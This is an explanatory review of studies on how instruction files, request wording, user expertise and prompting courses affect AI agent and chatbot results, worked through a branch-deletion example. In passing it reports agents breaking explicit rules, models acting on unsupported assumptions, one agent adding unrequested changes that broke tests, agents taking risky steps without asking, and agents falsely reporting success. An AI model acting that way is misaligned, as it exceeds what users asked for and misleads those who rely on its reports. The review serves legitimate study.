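*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule simple enough for a program to check, so no judge was needed. McMillan told Claude Code to start every function it wrote or modified with a specific short comment. Without the rule, the agent never did so in 1,669 functions. With it, the comment appeared in roughly 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons. Writing the rule down had a large effect, but the agent still didn't follow it about a third of the time.

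Neither the length of the file containing the rule, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it detectably affected compliance. The task mattered more, with compliance at 84.4% when the agent built a simple button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to decline as the agent wrote more functions, but McMillan noticed this only during the analysis and wants others to confirm it. Users who depend on a rule therefore have reason to check the later parts of a long job as well as the beginning.

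In a smaller test with nine older models, *Harness-IF* put contradictory rules in different places to see which the agent would follow. The agents gave equal priority to rules in the user's message, a project file and the system prompt, and lower priority to rules in tool descriptions. A team can put its rule about release branches in a project file once and expect agents to give it about as much priority as a reminder from each programmer.

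### When the added information is wrong or unnecessary

A longer instruction can also contain more mistakes. Suppose an employee tells an agent that customers can't log in because the password check is broken, when the real cause is an expired security certificate. "Customers can't log in" would have been a better instruction, because the wrong diagnosis leads the agent to look for the problem in the wrong place.

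In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when an agent's surroundings reveal a problem with the instruction. They stopped recorded sessions at the point where the agent should have noticed the problem, then asked different models for the next action. The 11 models they tested in full made things up or acted on unsupported assumptions in 20% to 49% of these cases.

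The cases mix misleading instructions with ambiguous and incomplete ones, so the effect of a mistaken diagnosis alone is unknown. The models are also old, and the AI judge that scored them agreed with human readers only about three-quarters of the time. Even so, a course could reasonably teach people to describe the symptom and label their explanation as a guess.

Projects that keep standing instructions for agents offer a test of whether additional background helps. The instructions are usually in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness gives the agent at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, found at least one rule in 98.2% of the projects' instructions. The most common specific subjects were writing tests and checking the work before declaring it done, each covered in about half of the projects.

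Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without instruction files such as AGENTS.md. On average, the success rate was 2.4% higher with files written by the projects' developers and 2% lower with files written by an AI model, but both differences could be due to chance. The AI-written files increased costs by more than 20%, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

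The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned a package tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains the extra cost. Project overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no clear benefit either. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. Khatri examined runs that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked engineering skill, which facts about the project would not have supplied. However, the study was small and would have had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point improvement.

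A warning in one project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes did seem to save time. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, although this comparison covers only five tasks.

These results are compatible with AM-Bench, because the agents already had detailed requests. Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI model rewrite every task into a standard description, averaging 212 words, that included the expected behaviour and a specification. An AGENTS.md file could add background to such a request but could seldom supply a missing goal. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include in the file only what the agent needs and can't already find in the project's documentation. The same advice would suit a course for users.

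Extra rules can also conflict with the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page file with two rules that turned out to clash. One was to do exactly what the task asked, and the other was to add idempotency keys, which are codes that stop a system from processing the same request twice. The tasks had not asked for these keys.

Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the extra reading didn't cause the drop. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the worst results came from four small projects.

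McMillan also tested a contradictory rule and found no effect on compliance with the original one. Which rule an agent follows may therefore depend on the agent and the task. Removing the contradiction is easier for a user than predicting which rule the agent will follow.

### The branch request, line by line

The programmer's fuller branch request asks for a list that shows only unfinished work, but it also tells the agent to keep every release branch. Those two wishes conflict if a release branch is already finished. A version that avoids the conflict could read:

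> Delete branches only on my laptop, in the web-shop repository. Change nothing on the shared server, and keep every branch whose name starts with "release". Delete a branch only if GitHub shows its pull request as merged. You are done when no branch with a merged pull request is left on my laptop, apart from the release ones. Before deleting anything, show me the list and wait for my answer.

| Line | What it adds | Closest measured effect | Measured by |
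|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | Safe success rose from 8.6% with the vaguest target to 67.9% with a named one, among runs that acted | Ji and colleagues |
| 2 | Constraints | Compliance rose from 46.6% with ambiguous constraints to 98.7% with clear ones | Huang and colleagues |
| 3 | Context | Success rose from 19.4% with context missing to 76.5% with a complete request | Huang and colleagues |
| 4 | Goal | Success rose from 25.0% with an ambiguous goal to 76.5% with a complete request | Huang and colleagues |
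| 5 | A pause for approval | None | – |

The programmer can't add these gains together, because they come from averages over many tasks, and each gain in AM-Bench is the effect of filling a single gap in an otherwise complete request. The evidence matches the first line most closely, since UnderSpecBench includes the task of deleting stale branches.

Agents often break explicit rules, so the second line may fail even though it is clear. If a deletion on the server would do serious damage, the programmer or an administrator should also block it with a permission setting.

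The third line works only if the team merges all its work through GitHub. If the programmer isn't sure of that, asking the agent to check first would be better than stating a rule that might be wrong. The fourth line gives the agent a stopping point, and is probably the easiest to leave out here because the third implies most of it.

Neither experiment can show how much the fifth line helps, because UnderSpecBench let agents act without approval and AM-Bench never answered them. The line is still worth including because agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when the consequences were far-reaching as when they were limited, so a user who wants a pause before a risky step should ask for one. The agent might skip the pause, but if it complies, the programmer can catch a mistake in any of the other lines before it does damage.

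A programmer who has time for only one line should write the first one. "Only on my laptop" specifies the target and sets a limit in four words, and it addresses the mistake that could make colleagues lose their work.

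## How much users differ in skill, and whether it matters

Prompting skill, as people tend to use the term, combines wording, knowledge of the subject and the habit of checking, and a course could improve one without the others. For example, two programmers might ask an agent to delete branches and both leave out "only on my laptop". One has the limit in mind but doesn't think to write it down. The other doesn't know that the server keeps its own copies, so advice about clear writing wouldn't help. Either may still lose nothing if they read the list of branches before approving it.

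Users clearly differ in these respects. It is harder to say which difference affects results, because most studies measure a mixture.

### Wording on its own

Before agents were common, researchers had noticed that people struggle to word prompts. Shome and colleagues summarize that earlier work, including a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, as finding that non-experts try out prompts opportunistically and struggle to form a stable idea of how the model behaves.

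*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) came close to isolating the effect of wording. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator at least ten times, and randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. The target picture stayed on the screen, so participants needed no special knowledge and could check the result at a glance.

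People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 gave 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from how people wrote for DALL-E 3. Their prompts were 24% longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again.

The 49% is a share of the average gain from a better model, not a measure of the gap between good and bad users. That gain was only about 0.19 standard deviations, so adapted wording contributed roughly 0.09. Participants adapted by trial and error in under half an hour, without a course. Someone who delegates a long task to an agent sees fewer results and has less chance to learn this way.

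### What first-time agent users don't know

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each person tried two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with OpenAI's Operator or a competitor, Manus. Many hesitated over the first message because they didn't know how much to write or what the agent would do with it. The researchers call this "prompt gambling".

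Some participants thought they had to break the task into steps, so they sent only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Others wrote a very detailed first message to keep the agent from going astray. One participant explained that gaps arise because the agent "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

Operator sometimes asked users to take over its browser and sign in to a website. Some users thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error. Operator often froze without a message, so many of its users didn't realise anything had gone wrong.

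Most of these problems come from not knowing how the product works, and a short demonstration might clear up several of them. But the study can't show how much this lack of knowledge worsens results. It had no experienced users for comparison, and participants generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple.

### The same agent with different people's guidance

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) tested how the same agent performed with guidance from different people. Six employees of a large company, all daily users of language models, each watched recordings of a web agent failing at three tasks, then edited the agent's written plan to help it succeed. The researchers then ran the agent many times with each person's edits.

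Success rates ranged from 58.3% with one person's guidance to 88.9% with another's. But the participants worked on two sets of tasks, and one set included a flight search that was much harder than the rest. Comparing people only on the same tasks narrows the range.

| Tasks | Participant | Own rating of advanced prompting skill (1–5) | Success with their guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, prices, news | 1 | 5 | 75.0 |
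| Flights, prices, news | 5 | 2 | 70.0 |
| Flights, prices, news | 3 | 4 | 58.3 |
| Housing, pets, publications | 6 | 5 | 88.9 |
| Housing, pets, publications | 4 | 5 | 80.0 |
| Housing, pets, publications | 2 | 4 | 68.9 |

The best and worst guidance were 17 points apart on the first set and 20 on the second. That is still a large difference, but it rests on three people per set. People who gave themselves the top rating did best in both sets, yet the person with the lowest rating beat someone who claimed much more skill, so an employer shouldn't rely on self-ratings to decide who needs a course.

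On average, the edits raised success by only 5.4 points over the unedited plan. Each participant spent about half an hour on the edits for three tasks, including finding out what had gone wrong. One said they could have done the task themselves in the time it took to write the guidance.

Liu and colleagues then had the agent attempt each task repeatedly and build a plan from its successes and failures, with checks at the steps where it tended to go wrong. This plan succeeded 86.5% of the time. Nine participants, four of them from the first group, then reviewed such plans, and with their edits the success rate was 87.0%. Differences between users mattered much less once the system had improved, at least on repetitive web tasks that the agent could practise.

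### Fluent users and visible failures

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied user skill and failure in a sample of about 27,000 ordinary English chats from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each chat on a four-level scale from minimal to high. A group of models then looked for failures and judged whether they were visible.

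A failure is visible when the user reacts to it openly, for example by correcting the model. In an invisible failure, the user may accept a confident but false answer, or the model may give a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask. The user may also leave without getting what they came for.

Potts and Sudhof's main analysis covers 20,969 chats and excludes two unusual batches that would have distorted it. At least one failure occurred in 64% of the chats with the most fluent users and 24% of those with the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Multiplying these shares gives visible failures in about 38% of all chats with the most fluent users and invisible ones in 26%, compared with 3% and 21% for the least fluent.

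| Outcome of the chat | Least fluent users (%) | Most fluent users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 76 | 36 |
| Visible failure only | 3 | 38 |
| Invisible failure only | 21 | 14 |
| Both | 1 | 12 |

(The first column sums to 101 because of rounding.) Potts and Sudhof emphasise that 86% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22% for the most fluent. As a share of all chats, the figures are 21% and 14%, a much smaller gap. If chats with both visible and invisible failures are included, the most fluent users look slightly worse, at 26% against 21%.

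The link between fluency and visibility is also partly circular. Claude rated users as fluent when they refined their requests and questioned the answers, and those same reactions make a failure visible. Someone who spots an error and fixes it outside the chat would look both less fluent and less aware of the failure. Each rating also covers only one chat, so an expert who asks one simple question and leaves can look like a novice.

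Fluent users failed more often partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. Potts and Sudhof therefore fitted a statistical model that holds complexity, length and subject area constant. In this model, each step up in fluency multiplies the odds of a chat without failures by about 1.12. Three steps multiply the odds by 1.4, which would raise a 76% chance of a chat without failures to about 82%.

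Even this modest advantage is uncertain. A chat gets longer when the user keeps correcting mistakes, so holding length constant may hide some of the fluent users' failures. But the model counts a chat as failed even if the user later got the error fixed, which understates what fluent users achieved.

The chats also involved older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini, and did not include agents, whose mistakes can be harder to undo. The study is reasonable evidence that active users expose more failures, but only weak evidence that skilled users prevent them.

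### Experience and knowledge of the subject

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task, and 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

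These users may have learned by practice, as Anthropic suggests. But people who got little out of Claude may have stopped using it before six months, and early adopters may have been more capable from the start. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. If practice explains their advantage, employees will gain some of it without a course.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task, whatever their job. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they told the agent exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and caught a case the script mishandled.

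| Outcome | Novice (%) | Intermediate to expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15 | 28–33 |
| At least partial success | 77 | 91–92 |
| At least partial success after the session hit trouble | 60 | 80–81 |
| User gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19 | 5–7 |

The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate users, so a working grasp of the task seems to be enough. Training novices to that level could achieve more than an advanced course for people who are already competent.

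Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than a coding background. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had hard evidence of success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. They at least partly succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 88% for everyone else.

The expertise rating reflects wording and checking as well as knowledge, because Claude based it on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating also came from the same transcript as the outcome, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert.

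*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) helps show at which stage of an exchange things go wrong. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some were randomly assigned one of three language models to help them, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

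| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition (%) |
|---|---|
| A model answered alone, with the full scenario | 94.9 |
| A model mentioned one while talking to a participant | About 69 |
| The participant named one in the final answer | Below 34.5 |

The first drop, about 26 points, happened partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, although the participants had the whole scenario in front of them. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. Better instructions might have prevented some of this drop, but the models also misread some messages and gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but only one got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

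The second drop was larger, at least 34 points, and it came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants reported, 39% were correct, so participants did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A clearer first message wouldn't have helped them tell which suggestions were correct.

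People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming medical conditions. When the researchers had a language model play the patient instead, it named a relevant condition in 61% of cases with the same assistants. The simulated patient had medical knowledge, so this doesn't isolate communication either, but it shows how much the result depends on who is using the assistant.

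Bean and colleagues didn't compare skilled users with unskilled ones, and seeking medical advice differs from giving an agent a task at work. Still, an employee who asks an agent to analyse accounts they don't understand has a similar problem, because they may not recognise the right answer.

### The habit of checking

Users who write good instructions don't always check the results carefully. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 Claude conversations. When Claude produced something such as code or a document, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to give an example. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts.

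Users may have checked the work elsewhere, for instance by running the code, and Anthropic didn't measure its quality. Even so, a course that graded people on their instructions would have rated these users highly without testing whether they noticed mistakes.

Users also check the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, which covers the same research, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes that increase as small.

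Users who let routine steps run without approval and watch for unusual ones may check an agent's actions better than users who click "approve" every time, but only if they know enough to recognise what is unusual. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the permission requests Claude Code shows them, and warns that such reviews can become habitual. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands.

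Of the three abilities, knowledge of the subject has the strongest support. It is the most natural explanation for why Bean and colleagues' participants passed over correct suggestions and why people outside software do nearly as well as programmers with a coding agent. Checking helps users catch failures, but the evidence that it improves the final result is weaker. There is little evidence that wording differs enough between users to matter by itself. Ji and colleagues found that naming the target made agents much safer, but users can do this only if they know that two targets exist.

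A course in writing instructions may still help, because it can prompt people to state what they already know and teach them facts about the agent and the systems it works with. Trials are needed to show whether such courses work. The studies of skill suggest that the content should depend on the job, because an accountant and a programmer need to know different things to write a good instruction.

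### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Jahani and colleagues have a simple theory of why a better model should help weaker users most. They assume that users keep improving a prompt until further effort isn't worth it, which gives a final quality of

Q = 1 − k ÷ (θ × s)

Here θ is the model's ability, s is the user's skill and k is the cost of effort. Suppose k is 0.1 and the model's ability is 0.5. A user with a skill of 0.5 reaches a quality of 0.6, and a user with a skill of 1 reaches 0.8. If the model's ability doubles to 1, the same users reach 0.8 and 0.9, so the gap between them halves.

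Consistent with the theory, DALL-E 3 helped weak performers significantly more than strong ones in their experiment. The published coefficients fit the average gain only if performance is measured on a scale up to about 100. If so, the weakest tenth gained about twice as much as the strongest tenth.

Automatic rewriting worked less well. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, without the user's knowledge. This reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%, because the rewriting often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. Today's models would probably rewrite more faithfully, but they still can't add facts the user hasn't given them.

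The evidence on knowledge is less encouraging. Between October 2025 and April 2026, success in Claude Code rose for people in software jobs and for everyone else, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't report whether the larger gap between novices and experts changed. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and say it is unclear whether later gains on medical tests would carry over to real users.

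A course that focuses on phrasing is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than one that teaches people what their agent can access and how to recognise a wrong result.

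## What trials of instruction-writing training found

No published trial appears to have measured whether teaching people to write instructions reduces AI agents' failures at work. Researchers have taught people to write prompts for chatbots and code generators, then scored the prompts or the model's output. Most courses raised these scores, but there is much less evidence that the gains last or that the training improves anything beyond the exercise.

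### How the trials worked

*Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (Xiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which randomly assigned 979 students in an introductory programming course at a North American university to one of four exercises on using AI as a tutor. The first group read a short reminder that relying on AI for code harms learning. The second read comic strips in which fictional students wrote good prompts. The third chose the right parts of a prompt from a list. The fourth also wrote the prompt out, and GPT-4o checked it and pointed out what was missing.

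Before and after the exercise, each student wrote a prompt meant to help a classmate who was stuck on a program without simply giving them the answer. Research assistants scored the prompts on five parts: the kind of problem, its context, a teaching method, the learner's level, and limits such as not giving the full solution.

In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) compared a 45-minute lesson on prompting with an equally long lesson on reading code. They randomised engineering students by session and analysed results from 55 of them. Each test problem showed a small program's inputs and outputs, such as a list of numbers before and after the program removed the negatives and zeros. The student had to work out the rule and describe it well enough for a model to write code that passed the tests.

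*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment, which tested 30 novices before and after training. In each test, they studied an existing application, such as a travel adviser or a game of Connect4, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. For training, half of them watched a 20-minute video of general prompting advice and practised with ChatGPT. The other half described the requirements of two practice applications to a tutoring program, which asked about anything they had missed and showed them what a vague requirement could lead to, such as a Tetris game whose pieces could move upwards.

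Two smaller studies trained professionals but had no control group. In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 developers at the consulting firm Accenture an hour with a tutor built into their code editor. The tutor asked questions such as what a function should do with empty input. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues taught a two-hour workshop to 29 science journalists in Switzerland, who wrote one social media post about a medical study before the workshop and another afterwards. The workshop used ChatGPT-3.5 in April 2024, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

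| Trial | Skill | Retention | Transfer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 0.23 to 0.74 with the best exercise, 0.24 to 0.32 with the reminder | 47% of the gain from the best exercise | No significant difference in exam results | – |
| Tran and colleagues | +10.8 points, against +1.1 in the control group (not significant) | – | – | +35.4 points, against +21.9 (significant) |
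| Ma and colleagues | +19.1 points, against +0.7 (significant) | – | – | – |
| Mehra and colleagues | 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100 | – | – | 13 of 15 reported more confidence |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | More use of the techniques taught | – | Mixed quality of posts | Self-rated expertise 3.4 to 3.7 out of 7 |

A dash means that the study reports no such result.

### What improved

The courses mainly taught people to leave less out. After requirement training, Ma and colleagues' participants missed an average of 3.2 requirements, down from 5.6. The number they got wrong or stated ambiguously rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. The Accenture developers in Mehra and colleagues' study already wrote clearly, scoring about 80 out of 100 for clarity both before and after training. Of the eight qualities measured, they improved most at saying how the code should handle errors (52.6 to 68.7) and stating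 constraints (50.5 to 66.5). The gain on constraints is encouraging because agents rarely ask about missing ones.

In the trial by Ma and colleagues, the requirements in people's prompts improved by 25.4 points, but the applications that GPT-4o built from them improved by only 12.7. The trained participants still averaged only 41% on the two measures combined. Tran and colleagues scored only the product. Their trained students solved 0.87 more problems out of eight than before, compared with 0.11 more in the control group. Because the sample was small, the true advantage could be anything from about zero to one and a half problems.

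Some of the measured gains are probably too high. Xiao and colleagues scored prompts for the five parts that three of their exercises had taught, so a student who wrote a good prompt that left some out would have lost marks. At Accenture, the model that coached the developers also graded them, and everyone received the same three tasks before the coaching and three different ones after it. If the later tasks were easier to describe, scores would have risen without any learning. Unlike the control group, the students in the 45-minute lesson had practised on the same kind of problem as the test. One of the researchers had designed the lesson and taught every session.

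The programming course also lost many participants. Of the 979 students, Xiao and colleagues analysed the 431 who gave valid answers at every stage, including an optional extra-credit question on the final exam. The four groups ended up similar in size and had nearly the same scores at the start, so the comparison may still be fair. But students who answer optional questions are probably more diligent than average, so a course that works for them might work less well for a whole workforce.

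### Reading, writing and feedback

Because the programming students did exercises of very different lengths, their results show roughly what extra effort buys.

| Exercise | Median time (minutes) | Score before | Score right after | Score weeks later | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 75% |
| Reading comic strips | 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Choosing parts of a prompt | 11.1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 38% |
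| Choosing, then writing with feedback | 36.9 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 47% |

The last column is the retention of each gain. For the writing exercise, it is

(0.47 − 0.23) ÷ (0.74 − 0.23) = 0.24 ÷ 0.51 = 0.47, or 47%.

The reminder's 75% is a large share of a tiny gain, so the scores are a better guide. Six or seven weeks later, the students who had written prompts with feedback scored significantly higher than every other group. They had also spent about twelve times as long on the exercise as the students who read comics, although some of that time was idle. The design doesn't show whether the writing, the feedback or the extra time made the difference. An employer might reasonably prefer the three minutes of reading, since the result weeks later was 0.39 and the extra half-hour added only 0.08.

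Passive instruction did much worse in the trial by Ma and colleagues, where people who watched a video and then practised alone hardly improved. The two tests probably demand different skills. A student can memorise a list of five parts from a comic strip, but a person describing an unfamiliar game has to notice which details matter. An agent's user needs something closer to the second skill, because the important limit is different for every task.

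Practice didn't help this group much either, although they could see what ChatGPT produced. Several found its answers too unpredictable to learn from. When they could revise a prompt at the end, 2 of the 15 changed a requirement, and most of the others changed only the wording or nothing. In the group that received requirement training, 8 of 15 made a meaningful change to the requirements. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which beginners saw the code and test results their prompts produced but did not necessarily improve within 75 minutes.

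The tutoring program gave more useful feedback because it compared each answer with a prepared list of correct requirements. The program was right about 89% of the time. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of this feedback, since the video also taught different content, such as giving the model a persona. A course of this kind needs exercises with known answers, which an employer would have to write for its own systems. For the branch example, the exercise might be a repository with copies on a server, and the tutor would ask any programmer who wrote "clean up the old branches" which copies they meant.

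Feedback from a model can also be frustrating. The programming students who wrote prompts were more frustrated than the others, though their frustration was still below the middle of the scale. Some complained that the checker had rejected a correct prompt over a detail as small as a space. Frustrated students later reported using the method as often as the rest.

### Effects beyond the exercise

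Xiao and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' final exam results. They report average marks of 50.4% to 55.0% in the text but 67% to 71% in the table. They report the same statistical test with both sets of figures, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which set is right, but the size of any difference is uncertain.

Students with better prompting scores right after the exercise scored slightly higher on the exam, by 0.09 percentage points for each extra prompting point. The researchers acknowledge that good students may do well on both. All four groups said they had used the method more than once a week since the exercise, and the group that wrote prompts with feedback reported no more use than the group that spent less than a minute reading a reminder.

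An exam is also a poor measure of how someone would perform at work. The students learned to ask for hints instead of answers, whereas someone who delegates a task to an agent wants it done. Their results are better evidence of how quickly people forget a prompting lesson than of how the lesson would benefit a business.

The journalists did a task closer to their normal job, and their posts showed little sign of improvement. Four experts scored each post, adding points for depth and subtracting points for errors. After the workshop, scores rose from −1.31 to −0.69 for posts about a study of psychiatric hospital care but fell from 0.13 to −0.62 for posts about a study of gun violence. The average across the two topics barely changed. Bashardoust and colleagues describe both changes as not significant, although their table lists both as significant. They estimate that a reliable answer would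 have needed 222 participants.

Workplace trials with thousands of users exist, but they tend not to test training. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) reports a six-month experiment at 66 large firms that randomly gave some workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Because the experiment randomised access and not training, it can't show whether a course would have made the assistant more useful. Phishing training has a longer record of tests on employees at work.

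### Confidence can grow without skill

After the 45-minute lesson, students' confidence in using language models for programming rose by 35.4 points on a 100-point scale. The control group's confidence rose by 21.9 points, more than half as much, although their lesson did not cover prompting and their test scores improved by only 1.1 points. Working through the test problems may have been enough to make them more confident.

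The higher confidence may be justified. Both groups started with confidence of about 3 out of 10 while solving nearly half of the problems, so some students may have underestimated themselves. Tran and colleagues did not compare each student's confidence with that student's results, so it is unclear whether the right students became more confident.

The professionals' ratings have a similar weakness. All 15 Accenture developers agreed that the coaching had made them better at writing prompts, but two had no measurable gain. Thirteen believed their new prompts could lead to better code, but nobody tested whether they did. The journalists rated themselves as more expert after their workshop, although the average quality of their posts stayed about the same.

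However, the journalists did not come to trust ChatGPT more. They rated it as slightly less helpful after the workshop, though the change could be due to chance, and one compared its writing to a "secondary school dissertation". A course can apparently make people both more confident in themselves and more critical of the tool, at least when the tool is weak enough for them to notice its faults.

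An employer who judged these courses by a satisfaction survey would have rated them all a success. Confidence could also change how people use agents, since someone who feels skilled might delegate a larger task or approve a command without reading it. None of these trials tested for that, but two experiments with other professionals show what can go wrong when people rely on incorrect model output.

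### When the model is wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited the model. The rest used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this task so that the spreadsheet looked complete but details in the notes changed the answer.

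| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand task: correct answer (%) | 84.5 | 70.6 | 60.0 |
| Brand task: time taken (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: rated coherence of the answer | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, having the model helped a lot, and prompting advice added a little more. On the brand task, the consultants who got the advice were wrong most often, though they finished fastest and their answers read as the most coherent. One explanation is that the advice helped them get polished answers from GPT-4, and the polish gave them less reason to question those answers.

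That explanation is plausible but unproven. With about 120 people in each group, the 10.6-point gap between the two AI groups could be chance (a simple test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.08). The harm from using GPT-4 on this task is much clearer than any additional harm from the advice. A current model might notice the details in the interview notes, but the same problem would then arise on whatever tasks that model gets wrong, and users wouldn't know in advance which tasks those are.

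Longer training that covers how to judge a model's output doesn't remove the problem either. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

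Physicians given correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

Every physician in this trial had received the training, so the damage might have been greater without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from AI support when they also receive AI-literacy training. Both findings can be true, since training may help people make better use of good advice but still leave them vulnerable to bad advice.

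Users whose agents falsely report success are in the same position as the physicians. A course for agent users should therefore include exercises in which the agent's report is wrong and the user has to discover the error, and it should score this skill separately from writing. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a randomised study of a short self-directed training programme, already counts filtering and verifying a model's output as part of the competence people need.

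### From chat and classrooms to agents

People can learn within about an hour to state more of what they want. This is the most transferable result, because stating more remedies an underspecified instruction whether a chatbot or an agent receives it. Newer models don't seem to make the skill redundant. When Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a more advanced model, the rank correlation between the quality of the requirements and the quality of the output was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o.

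But the tests left out much of what makes it difficult to write instructions for agents. Participants did not have to say which of several similar objects the model should change, although naming the target made the largest difference in Ji and colleagues' experiments on operations work. They also did not have to set limits on what the model could delete or send. The worst result of a bad prompt was a broken game or a poor post, which the participant could throw away.

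The tests also gave participants most of the facts they needed. A student who sees a list before and after a program changes it can work out the rule with enough thought, but a programmer cannot deduce that the server keeps its own branches. None of the trials measured the effect of teaching people such facts about the systems they work with.

Participants also had time and knew that someone would grade their prompts. The Accenture developers had ten minutes per prompt. After requirement training, the novices spent 19 minutes on their final test, compared with 14 in the other group, and wrote prompts that were 74% longer. Someone who gives an agent thirty small tasks a day won't take this much care over each one, so training probably improves everyday instructions less than it improved the test prompts.

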